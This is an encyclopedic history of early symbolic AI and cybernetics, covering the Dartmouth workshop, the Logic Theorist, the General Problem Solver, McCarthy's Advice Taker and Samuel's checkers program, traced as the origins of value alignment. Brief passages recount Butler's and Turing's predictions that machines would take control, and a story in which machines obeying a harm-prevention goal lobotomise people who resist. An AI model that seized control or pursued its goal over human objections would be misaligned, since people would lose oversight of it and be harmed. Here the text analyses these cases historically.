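# Symbolic AI in the 1950s and 1960s and the Origins of the Value Alignment Problem

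## Background: symbolic AI, cybernetics and the question of machine values

The value alignment problem is how to make the objective an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on match what people value. The objective is whatever the system actually works to bring about, in whatever form its builders put it there. For example, a driver asks a navigation app for the fastest route to the hospital, and the app picks the road with the shortest predicted travel time, which is a farm track covered in snow. The app is working as designed, but its calculation includes only travel time, and the driver also wanted to arrive safely. The driver can still see the snow and turn round. People are less able to intervene in this way when machines act faster than people can watch them, or do work that nobody can check.

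The term "value alignment" dates from 2014, but the question of whether machines will have the goals we want is about half a century older. In the 1950s researchers wrote the first programs that pursued goals by manipulating symbols. This approach, later called symbolic AI, represents knowledge, problems and goals as explicit symbols and applies rules to them. Around 1960 a few people began to ask whether the goals in such machines would be the right ones. Some of them did not work on symbolic AI. The best known of these, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The founders of AI were trying to get away from cybernetics, so it is not obvious how much symbolic AI contributed to the question, and judging that requires some knowledge of both traditions.

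### From numbers to symbols

Computers of the early 1950s filled rooms and mostly did arithmetic. The stored program separated them from desk calculators. *Conjoined Twins*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, traces this design to a draft report that the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in early 1945. The instructions are stored in the machine's memory as numbers, each at a numbered address. The machine fetches the number at one address, carries out the operation it stands for, and goes on to the next address, unless the instruction sends it to a different one depending on a result.

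Just as the digits 05 can stand for "add", other digits can stand for a letter, a chess piece or the word "implies". If a programmer assigns 31 to p, 32 to q and 70 to "implies", the formula "p implies q" becomes 31 70 32. If the memory also holds 31 on its own, meaning that p is true, a short program can look for a row that begins 31 70 and write down the next code, 32, meaning that q is true. The machine reaches this valid conclusion only by comparing and copying numbers.

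People who called computers thinking machines meant different things by it. Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, wrote the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains* (1949). He considered any device a mechanical brain if it handled information and had flexible control over the order of its own operations, including one that readers could build at home from relays and two light bulbs. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who came to computers partly through Berkeley's book, had a narrower definition. He thought a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it processed a payroll or solved a differential equation numerically. Haigh calls this narrower view a retreat, since AI began by giving up the idea that every computer thinks. It was also a minority view. According to Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, only a very small group believed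 at the start of the 1960s that computing could be qualitative as well as numerical.

### The Dartmouth proposal and workshop

Artificial intelligence got its name from a grant application written in August 1955 by John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested funding for ten men to work for two months, based on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on language, concepts, problem solving or self-improvement. They wrote that the main obstacle was "our inability to write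 programs taking full advantage of what we have", more than the machines' speed or memory.

This conjecture implies that if someone can state exactly what a mind does when it learns or reasons, a programmer can make a machine do the same, even if the machine does not resemble a brain. The four proposers did not extend the idea to judging what is worth doing, though it might seem to apply there too. Their seven topics were computers, language, neuron nets, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction and randomness. None of these concerns what an intelligent machine should be for. Self-improvement comes closest. The proposers supposed that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but they left open by what standard it would count as better.

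McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid. Proving a theorem easily meets this definition, but running a household as the family would like does not, because nobody knows how to write the checking procedure. The definition was a sensible way to start a science, but it also kept questions of value off the early agenda without anyone deciding to exclude them.

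The workshop was less organized than its reputation suggests. The fullest record is Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws mostly on the notes of one participant, Ray Solomonoff, and which she admits gives a "Ray's eye view". According to those notes, the workshop ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August 1956. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who was working on how a machine could make predictions from examples, stayed throughout. On a typical day, three to eight people met on the top floor of the mathematics department. One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary there. The word came to mean a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing the best answer, and much of early AI consisted of finding such rules.

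Ray Solomonoff's list of people who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop has twenty entries. It includes Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, who was writing a program to play checkers. It also includes two prominent cyberneticists, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, but not Norbert Wiener. Wiener is thirtieth of thirty-two names on a list by another participant, Trenchard More, though More mixed attendees with people who had only been suggested.

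The Dartmouth participants produced no joint work. McCarthy suggested chess as a common project, but the others at best tolerated the idea, and Minsky was "very much against" it. Three decades later, in *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that nearly everyone came for short periods and continued their existing work. Only Samuel and the team of Newell, Simon and their programmer Cliff Shaw had results from running programs. The team's program proved theorems in logic. "Minsky and I had theories," McCarthy wrote. At the time, Ray Solomonoff listed among the benefits of the summer that he "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is".

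The summer study's lasting contribution was the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy had just edited a volume of papers with Shannon, who insisted on a modest title, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. For the summer study he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Melanie Mitchell writes that the meeting did not bring the promised advances but did set the new field apart from several related efforts.

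### Search and feedback

The chief of those related efforts was cybernetics. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy said he had invented the new term partly to distance himself from cybernetics. Its concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided to him, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

Feedback means that a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. A thermostat works this way, and so does a helmsman; Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. The cyberneticists thought that animals and machines could both use feedback to steer themselves towards a goal, and that the physics of the steering could be much the same in a nerve and in a circuit. From 1946 to 1953 they argued about brains, computers and learning at a series of conferences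 sponsored by the Macy Foundation.

At Dartmouth, Ashby described his homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. The needles stayed near the centre while the system was stable. When something upset it, a needle would swing over and hit a stop, which made the machine rewire its own input connections using rotary switches. If the new wiring was unstable, another needle hit a stop and the machine rewired itself again, until it found a stable arrangement and the needles settled. Ashby noted how remarkable this behaviour looks when part of the mechanism is hidden. People called it self-organisation because no one told the machine which wiring to adopt.

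Ray Solomonoff and More wrote down two weaknesses of the homeostat. It kept no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning to cope with situation A and then with B, it took just as long to cope with A again. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units.

Newell, Simon and Shaw's theorem-proving program treated reasoning as a branching tree, where each branch was a sequence of permitted steps from what the program already had, and it used heuristics to cut off branches that looked unpromising. The goal in such a program is a string of symbols in memory that someone can print out, read and replace. The homeostat, by contrast, has no separately stored goal. Its needles settle at the centre because its stops and switches leave it no other resting place, so Ashby would have had to change the apparatus to change the goal.

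This difference probably matters most for the question of machine values. Here, "machine values" means whatever serves as goals or standards in a machine, without implying that the machine cares about anything. Symbolic AI made goals readable, but its practitioners did not necessarily worry about them. Cyberneticists had different reasons to think about purpose, because they studied systems that keep moving toward some state despite obstacles, and such a system will move just as steadily toward a badly chosen state.

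McCarthy also distinguished between programming computers and building machines. In the same review, he wrote that von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought of programming as the key to AI, whereas Newell, Simon and Samuel had already written programs by the time of Dartmouth. He granted that Alan Turing had identified programming as the key in 1950, in a paper that hardly any of the AI pioneers seem to have read early on.

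### A split that was never clean

Some participants later made this history too neat. Newell described it as a series of splits between symbolic and "continuous" systems, in which the continuous people "ended up in electrical-engineering departments" and the AI people in computer science. He belonged to the symbolic side, which had won by the time he gave this account. Haigh cites an analysis of citations in which work on neural networks, the brain-inspired branch, was more prominent than symbolic AI through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell well behind only in the 1970s and 1980s. Symbolic AI was therefore one of several competing approaches when the first serious arguments about machine goals appeared.

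Minsky had worked on neural networks before he turned to symbols. He had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets, and he wrote his 1954 Princeton thesis on the subject. "Neuron nets" was the third topic of the Dartmouth proposal, and Rochester was also simulating them. Minsky turned to symbols around the summer of 1956. He later credited the change to Ray Solomonoff, whose scheme for learning from examples, he wrote, "completely replaced my older approach". Solomonoff's scheme was a hybrid that manipulated symbols but also gave each one a numerical value for how well it had served in prediction.

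Samuel is even harder to classify. He worked with the symbolic group and attended their workshop, and his checkers program searched ahead through possible moves much as their programs searched through possible proofs. But it scored each position by adding up weighted features of the board, and it adjusted the weights itself based on its results. Because it learned the weights that determined which positions counted as good, it was closer to present-day machine learning than to a theorem prover.

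Cybernetics also influenced symbolic AI. When McCarthy asked Minsky about his influences, Minsky denied any from Wiener or von Neumann, whose ideas he disagreed with, but named McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts, both central figures in cybernetics. On the day of Ashby's talk, Ray Solomonoff noted that McCarthy thought the only real problem was search and how to speed it up, and that Ashby "feels the same but has fewer ideas".

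### The people

Newell and Simon, both at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, worked in symbolic AI. So did McCarthy, who moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and by 1962 to Stanford. Minsky, at MIT, worked in symbolic AI from 1956 on. Samuel was associated with this group but used different methods. Wiener, also at MIT, founded cybernetics. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, belonged to neither symbolic AI nor cybernetics, though his early speculations on intelligent machines were about perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, used symbolic methods to write a famous conversational program and then became the sharpest critic of the people around him. Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, was an AI researcher who helped found the field at Edinburgh,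 but his early interest was in machines that learn.

### Two earlier warnings

People worried about machines long before symbolic AI and cybernetics. On 13 June 1863, The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's new theory to steam engines and watches. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to us.

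Butler thought at first that life under the machines might be comfortable. He reasoned that we treat our animals kindly because we depend on them, and that machines would depend on us for feeding, repair and reproduction. But this argument holds only while machines need us, and Butler himself pointed out that people were busy making machines that make machines. He ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since in the same letter he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines".

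Butler said little about what the machines would be trying to do. He gave them no evil passions or ambition, only the calm "of a spirit that knows no wants". He remarked that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. A reader today might ask how creatures bred for usefulness came to be masters, and whether they would still be useful. Butler did not take up these questions at that point and turned instead to the size of watches.

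Turing took up the theme in 1951 in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip our feeble powers, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", citing Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

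Turing's "therefore" connects premises about ability to a conclusion about power. The inference needs a further premise about what the machines would aim at, which the passage doesn't supply. A very able machine might have an aim that gives it no use for control, or it might use control exactly as its makers would wish. In both Butler's letter and Turing's warning, the danger is that machines will become superior, and neither text yet discusses the goals that people put into machines.

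Fiction raised the question of machine values before science did. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" follow the instruction so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. The timeline describes the story in terms that philosophers coined decades later, which makes Williamson sound more like a theorist than he was, but the plot is about machines carrying out a goal that people chose. The timeline's earliest entry on the point from a researcher is from 1959, when Good wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He added that the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving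 human beings".

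## Goals as symbols: the Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and the Advice Taker

In symbolic AI, a program stores its goal as a description of the state it tries to reach. In the Logic Theorist, the theorem prover that Newell, Shaw and Simon designed in 1955 and 1956, the goal was the formula to be proved. The same team then wrote the General Problem Solver, which could take goals from more than one subject. McCarthy's Advice Taker, which existed only as a proposal, would have stored goals and facts as sentences in the same logical language. His example was the everyday goal of getting to the airport.

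### The Logic Theorist

People acted out the first run of the Logic Theorist without a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints Simon's recollection of an evening in January 1956 when he and Newell gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person acted as a subroutine or part of the program's memory. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, dates the first proofs by machine to late 1956 and early 1957, so McCarthy probably overstated the team's progress when he recalled that they had results from a running program at Dartmouth.

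The program worked on Chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter's theorems combine letters, which stand for arbitrary sentences, with words such as "or", "not" and "implies". In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) thought these theorems were about as difficult as high school geometry.

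The experimenters gave the program a list of expressions it could take as true: the axioms and any theorems already proved. They then gave it one more expression, the goal, and instructed it to find a proof. The goal had the same form as the expressions on the list, and only its place in memory distinguished it from them.

A proof is a series of expressions, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or something that follows from earlier lines by a rule. Substitution lets the program put any expression in place of a letter, provided it does so everywhere the letter appears. Replacement lets it swap "A implies B" for its definition, "not-A or B". Detachment lets it write down B once it has both A and "A implies B".

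A program that applied these rules to the axioms in every possible way would produce true formulas more or less forever, and hardly any would be useful. Newell and colleagues estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist instead worked backward from the goal. If it has to prove B and its memory holds "A implies B", it can try to prove A, because a proof of A would be enough. Similarly, if it has to prove "a implies c" and its memory holds "a implies b", it can try to prove "b implies c". Each new problem is an expression like the original one, so the program can apply the same methods to it and generate further problems.

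Newell and colleagues went through the proof of "p implies p", starting with the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)" in memory. The program looks for a known expression that turns into the goal by substitution, and finds none. It then tries detachment. From another theorem it constructs "p implies (p implies p)", so a proof of p would also prove the goal, and it sets out to prove p. This fails because p stands for any sentence, including false ones. Later the program starts from "p implies (p or p)" and needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

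The program generated the hopeless subgoal of proving p, which nobody had asked it to prove, by applying a correct rule to the goal it already had.

The team ran the experiments on JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation that did about 15,000 operations a second. They gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in the order of the book, and it added each theorem it proved to its list of known truths. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

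The program's success depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. With all the earlier theorems, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, but with only the axioms it failed. When the experimenters added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory and about 15 with the axioms and one other theorem, because the program tried more unproductive steps when it had the longer list.

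Shrager has since got the program running again from a 1963 listing, written in a later version of its programming language. It proved 16 of 23 theorems with a limit of 20,000 machine cycles on each. Once the program passes the limit, it starts no new subproblem, so it can abandon a goal only when time runs out.

The logician Hao Wang wrote in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". He reported that a program he had written in the summer of 1958 proved the same 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding input and output. Theorem 2.45 had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes and took Wang's program about 3 seconds. His computer was faster, but not nearly fast enough to explain the difference.

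Wang's criticism of the method seems right, at least for this branch of logic, where a systematic procedure can settle every formula. But the two sides also disagreed about what counted as success. Newell and his colleagues had set aside the standard algorithms because these did not give a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense, and they wanted a program that reasoned somewhat as people do. Wang wanted proofs, and saw no reason why his were less acceptable. The Logic Theorist's designers expressed their wish for humanlike reasoning through the methods they gave the program, not in the goal it held in memory, so even here the stated goal was only part of what they wanted.

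### The General Problem Solver

In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) wrote that a problem exists when a problem solver "desires some outcome or state of affairs" without immediately knowing how to attain it. The basic goal of the General Problem Solver (GPS) has the form "transform object a into object b", and no part of the program corresponds to the desire for an outcome.

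An object can be a formula, a chess position or the contents of a computer's memory. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. GPS can detect differences between two objects by comparing them, such as a letter that occurs in one formula but not the other. For the logic problems, the researchers also supplied a table of which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty.

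GPS uses these in means-ends analysis. It compares the present object with the goal object and picks out the most important difference. It then looks up an operator that affects this difference. If the operator fits the present object, GPS applies it and compares the result with the goal again. If the operator doesn't fit, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the object until it does.

Newell and colleagues compared this to a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start and needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent looks for a telephone. The parent needs the telephone only as a step towards getting the son to school.

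In the example they worked out for the program, GPS starts with the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and R". It makes three changes:

| Formula | Difference from the goal | Rule GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the left and should be on the right | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | The left part has "implies" and should have "or" | Rewrite "A implies B" as "not-A or B" |
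| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are the wrong way round | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

GPS set up 16 goals to make these three changes. Goal 1 was to transform the first formula into the last. GPS compared the two and found R on the wrong side, so Goal 2 was to reduce this difference in position. The table of operators listed the rule for swapping sides, and Goal 3 was to apply it. The rule works only on formulas of the form "A and B", so Goal 4 was to give the formula that form. The formula already had that form, with R as A and the part in brackets as B, so GPS made the swap. Goal 5 was to transform the new formula into the last one.

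To get rid of "implies" in the second change, GPS first picked a rule that converts between "or" and "and". That rule could not be applied to a formula containing "implies", so GPS arrived at the subgoal of getting rid of "implies", which was the problem it had started with. It rejected this subgoal because the difference was no easier than the earlier one, and went on to the next rule. That rule turned "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", since two negations cancel.

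GPS does reject some goals. Newell and colleagues described how the program first checks whether each goal is worth achieving and whether it is likely to achieve it. In the example, a subgoal is worth achieving if it makes the remaining problem easier. GPS can reject Goal 9 by this standard because Goal 9 serves Goal 1, but it has no standard for judging whether Goal 1 is worth achieving.

Means-ends analysis did not depend on logic. Given algebraic operators and suitable differences, GPS could also prove a trigonometric identity, which took 33 goals and subgoals. The method became a standard technique in AI, and the Turing Award citation published with Newell and Simon's lecture (1976) lists it among their contributions.

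GPS was also a psychological theory. Newell and colleagues had asked college students to think aloud while they solved logic problems, and they built the program to reproduce what the students said and wrote. (Shrager traces the Logic Theorist's methods to similar records, but according to the 1959 paper they came largely from the designers' introspection.) The experimenter gave the students their goal, and they had no particular reason to ask what the formula was for. The program reproduced this feature of the experiment along with the students' reasoning. Why a person takes up one goal and drops another is a question about motivation, which Simon did not discuss at length until 1967.

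### The Advice Taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program that people could improve just by telling it things. He had presented the idea at a 1958 conference in Teddington, England. Users would state facts and wishes as sentences in logic, and the program would deduce further sentences from them. It would add the declarative ones to its knowledge and carry out any imperative ones.

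In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The facts include at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home). A general rule makes "at" transitive, so if I am at the desk and the desk is at home, I am at home. The home is walkable, and the county, which contains both the home and the airport, is drivable. Further rules specify when a person can walk or drive from one place to another, and that anyone who has gone to a place is then at that place.

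The desk and the car are both at home, and the home is walkable, so I can walk from the desk to the car. Once I have done that, I am at the car. The car is at home, and the home and the airport are both in a drivable county, so I can drive to the airport, and after that I am at the airport. Another rule joins the two steps into one plan. What turns the plan into an action is this rule:

x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)

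"Canachult" is McCarthy's abbreviation for "can achieve ultimately". The rule means that the program should do y if x describes the present situation, doing y and then z will bring about w, and w is wanted. Here w is at(I, airport), which is wanted according to the premise want(at(I, airport)). The conclusion is do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk from the desk to the car".

The goal is now a sentence with the same standing as the facts. A user could add another goal without changing the rest of the program, and McCarthy expected people to tell the program what they wanted in this way. But "want" occurs in only one of the rules, as a condition rather than a conclusion. The program can therefore reason from a want to an action, but it cannot infer from the facts that something else would be worth wanting or that the trip is a bad idea. *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), McCarthy's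 revision of the example, again begins with the bare premise that being at the airport is wanted.

### Simon's value premises and satisficing

In all three designs, a person chooses the main goal and states it in the program's vocabulary before the work begins, and the program cannot assess whether the goal is a good one. In their 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues wrote that the digital computer had provided "operational and unobjectionable interpretations" of terms such as "purpose". This is fair if "purpose" means steering towards an end. The Logic Theorist selects its steps because of where they lead, and the program listing shows exactly how. But people also use the word to mean someone's reason for pursuing an end, and the programs contain no such reason.

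Simon had described human decisions in similar terms before he worked on computers. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a book about decisions in organisations, he treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from two kinds of premises. Factual premises are testable claims about the world and how it works. Value premises express what someone ought to aim at, and no test can show them to be true or false. For example, whether a second fire station would halve fire damage is a factual question, but whether that is worth a higher tax also depends on values. Simon held that facts alone cannot yield a value premise. An expert can therefore call a decision correct only relative to values that come from elsewhere, which in a democracy means from elected bodies.

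The airport example fits this account almost line by line. "I want to be at the airport" is the value premise, the sentences about the desk, car and county are the factual ones, and "walk to the car" is the decision. McCarthy need not have taken the distinction between facts and values from Simon, since it is much older than either of them. Simon's own work, though, leads fairly directly from the official who works out how to carry out a policy to the program that works out how to reach a given formula.

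In *Administrative Behavior*, employees let the organisation set their value premises only within what Simon called an area of acceptance. A clerk will type whatever letter the manager dictates, but will probably refuse to forge a signature. GPS has no such limit. It will work on any goal that someone can express in its vocabulary, and it fails only when it finds no way to reach the goal.

In the same book, Simon also listed three problems with describing decisions as a choice of means to given ends. First, people often state their ends incompletely, because they haven't considered what else they could achieve by choosing differently. Second, means are seldom neutral. During Prohibition, for example, questions about personal liberty and police methods soon overshadowed the original aim of temperance. Third, the language of means and ends tends to hide the importance of time. GPS, which Simon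 helped to design a decade later, runs on means-ends analysis and makes no provision for any of these problems. In logic it hardly needs to, since nobody is affected by the intermediate forms an expression takes during a proof.

In the mid-1950s Simon added an account of how people stop searching. The economic theory of the time assumed that a rational person compares all the options and takes the best, but Simon objected that people lack the information and computing power to do this. Instead, they set a level they would be content with and take the first option that reaches it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for instance, may decide on an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. People raise the level if good options are easy to find and lower it if options are scarce.

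The early programs satisfice too, though their standard is simpler. The Logic Theorist stops at the first proof it finds, GPS stops when no difference remains, and the Advice Taker would have acted on the first imperative it deduced. The Logic Theorist's proof of Theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one in *Principia*, and according to Shrager, Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. But the program's goal did not require a short proof, and it would also have stopped at a long and ugly one.

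Satisficing makes such a program less extreme than one that tries to maximize some quantity. A program that only has to get someone to the airport is finished on arrival, so it has no reason to take extreme measures to save another minute. This is some protection against a badly chosen goal, but it doesn't help with considerations that the goal leaves out. The seller who accepts the first sufficient offer may be selling to someone who will knock the house down. If the seller would mind that, the price was the wrong test, and stopping early doesn't correct it.

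### What the goal description leaves out

The audience at Teddington raised this difficulty straight away. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*, which I. J. Good had recently proposed. Most of his objections in *Discussion of the Paper* concerned the logic, but some concerned the trip itself. He asked whether it might sometimes be cheaper to take a taxi, whether the traveller couldn't cancel the flight, and how anyone could plan a trip to an airport without considering what time it was and when the plane left.

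The question about the taxi concerns costs that the goal does not mention. If McCarthy had added a taxi to the premises, the action rule would have supported calling one just as well as walking to the car, and the program would have done whichever it deduced first. It could not have preferred the cheaper option, because no premise refers to money. The suggestion of cancelling the flight goes further, since it treats being at the airport as a means to travel. The person presumably wants to travel for some further reason, and in some circumstances that reason will be a reason to stay at home. The program has only the goal of being at the airport. Simon had made the point about time in 1947.

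McCarthy replied that he had offered the trip as an example for thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem, and he agreed that a usable version would have to be more complex. He thought the simple version already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once they were solved, adding complexity would be easy. Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into those relevant to a problem and those irrelevant to it. Bar-Hillel's pessimism held up better over the following decades, partly because of the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969.

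However, a program given all the relevant facts would still lack premises about what matters to the traveller. The facts could include that a taxi costs more than the car, that the road is icy and that the traveller's daughter has a fever, and the program would still produce a plan to walk to the car, because none of these facts bears on whether at(I, airport) is true at the end. These missing value premises are a separate problem from the missing factual premises that Bar-Hillel mainly complained about, and neither he nor McCarthy discussed the problem under that description.

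Theorem proving had hidden this problem. When GPS has to produce "(Q or P) and R", the goal specifies every symbol of the result. Proving one formula also does not damage any other, because the axioms are still there afterwards. The goal of being at the airport specifies only one feature of the world, so everything else is free to change, including the traveller's bank balance and whatever is on the stove at home. Chess lies somewhere in between. A player can safely give up the queen to get checkmate, because only checkmate matters under the rules.

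The effect of omitting a concern depends on whether the program can represent it at all. GPS could solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If the programmer describes the boat and the banks correctly but forgets the condition about numbers, GPS will find a quick series of crossings that takes all six people to the far side. Some of the missionaries in the story would have been eaten on the way, but the program's memory would still place them on the far bank. None of its operators removes a person from the puzzle, so a printout of the final state would show nothing wrong.

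If the program can represent the concern but the goal doesn't mention it, the program will disturb it whenever that helps achieve the goal. Means-ends analysis encourages this, since GPS accepts new differences if they are easier to remove than the old one. But GPS measures differences only against the goal, so a change that doesn't affect the goal doesn't count as a difference, and GPS won't try to remove it.

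The programs were still harmless, because people also chose the operators. An Advice Taker that can only walk and drive cannot do much damage on the way to an airport, even if its goal mentions very little. This limit works well for a small program but weakens as people add operators to make the program more useful, because each new operator adds a way to disturb something that nobody thought to mention in the goal.

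Simon (1973) later came close to this point in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Before GPS can begin, he wrote, it needs a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing states, a set of operators, a set of differences, and a table connecting differences to operators. He argued that problems in the world rarely come in this form and that people put them into it, so that "there are no WSPs, only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers" (the abbreviations stand for well structured and ill structured problems). He wrote that AI researchers had usually studied the idealised problem and discussed only informally how well it matched the real one. He called this a defensible strategy but granted that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into structuring it.

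Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. At the start there is no definite test of a good design, and the list of things that might matter has no obvious end. Simon did not think this put such work beyond machines. He saw no real boundary between well-defined problems and problems like this one, and no reason to suppose that AI would need new kinds of processes to handle them. A program with a large enough memory could call up considerations as they became relevant, much as an architect does. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that GPS could only work on ready-made puzzles, but it is less helpful about values. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and Simon remarked that this did not greatly disturb Wright, though it probably disturbed his clients. Even if a program could recall everything about roofing materials, somebody would still have to specify whose opinion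 of a leak counts.

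## Values as numbers: Samuel's checkers program

A checkers program wins by leaving its opponent unable to move, a goal as definite as any formula the Logic Theorist had to prove. But for most of the game nobody can tell which moves lead to a win, because the game can continue in too many ways. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program therefore judged positions by a number that stood in for winning, and it partly learned how to calculate that number.

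Samuel worked on machine learning in his spare time at IBM. He had a checkers program running in 1952, finished the first version that learned in 1955, and showed it on television on 24 February 1956. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. He wrote that a problem suited to such a study needed definite rules, a definite goal, and at least one intermediate sign of progress that the programmer already knew to be good or bad. He noted that many economically important problems do not have definite rules.

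### Look-ahead and minimax

The program generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each, and so on, producing a branching tree. It normally looks at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It looks further along any line where a capture is pending, because the score of a position halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. It always stops at twenty moves, where the memory for storing them runs out. Samuel usually limited the program to about thirty seconds a move.

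The program then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that leaves the machine with the lowest score, so it can't simply head for the highest score in the tree. Instead, it gives each of the machine's moves the score of the position after the opponent's best reply, and picks the move with the highest score. Working backward through the tree, taking the minimum at the opponent's turns and the maximum at the machine's, is called minimax.

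The score itself comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Samuel's was mainly a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures how far the machine is ahead of its opponent on one feature of the board, such as the number of squares its pieces can move to. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature matters, and a negative weight means the feature counts against the machine.

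This example uses invented positions and weights. A one-piece lead is worth 40 points, a one-square lead in mobility 2, and one extra piece in the centre 5. The machine has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The last column shows the scores if mobility is worth 4 points instead of 2.

| Move | Reply | Pieces | Mobility | Centre | Score | Score with mobility at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
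| A | 1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 36 | 32 |
| A | 2 | −1 | +3 | +1 | −29 | −23 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +4 | +1 | 13 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 1 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 0 | +7 | −1 | 9 | 23 |

In the first set, move A could lead to the highest score, 36, but the opponent would answer with reply 2 and leave the machine at −29. Move B guarantees 12 and C guarantees 9, so the program plays B. With mobility at 4 points, B guarantees 14 and C guarantees 20, so it plays C. The rules, the goal and the search are the same in both cases, so the different move results only from the change in weight.

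The program need not examine every branch. With the original weights, B guarantees 12, and reply 1 to move C already limits the machine to 10, so nothing that follows reply 2 could make C the better choice. Skipping such branches never changes which move the program chooses. In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that this shortcut let a later version look about ten moves ahead in five minutes under ideal conditions, where a full search would have taken over a thousand hours.

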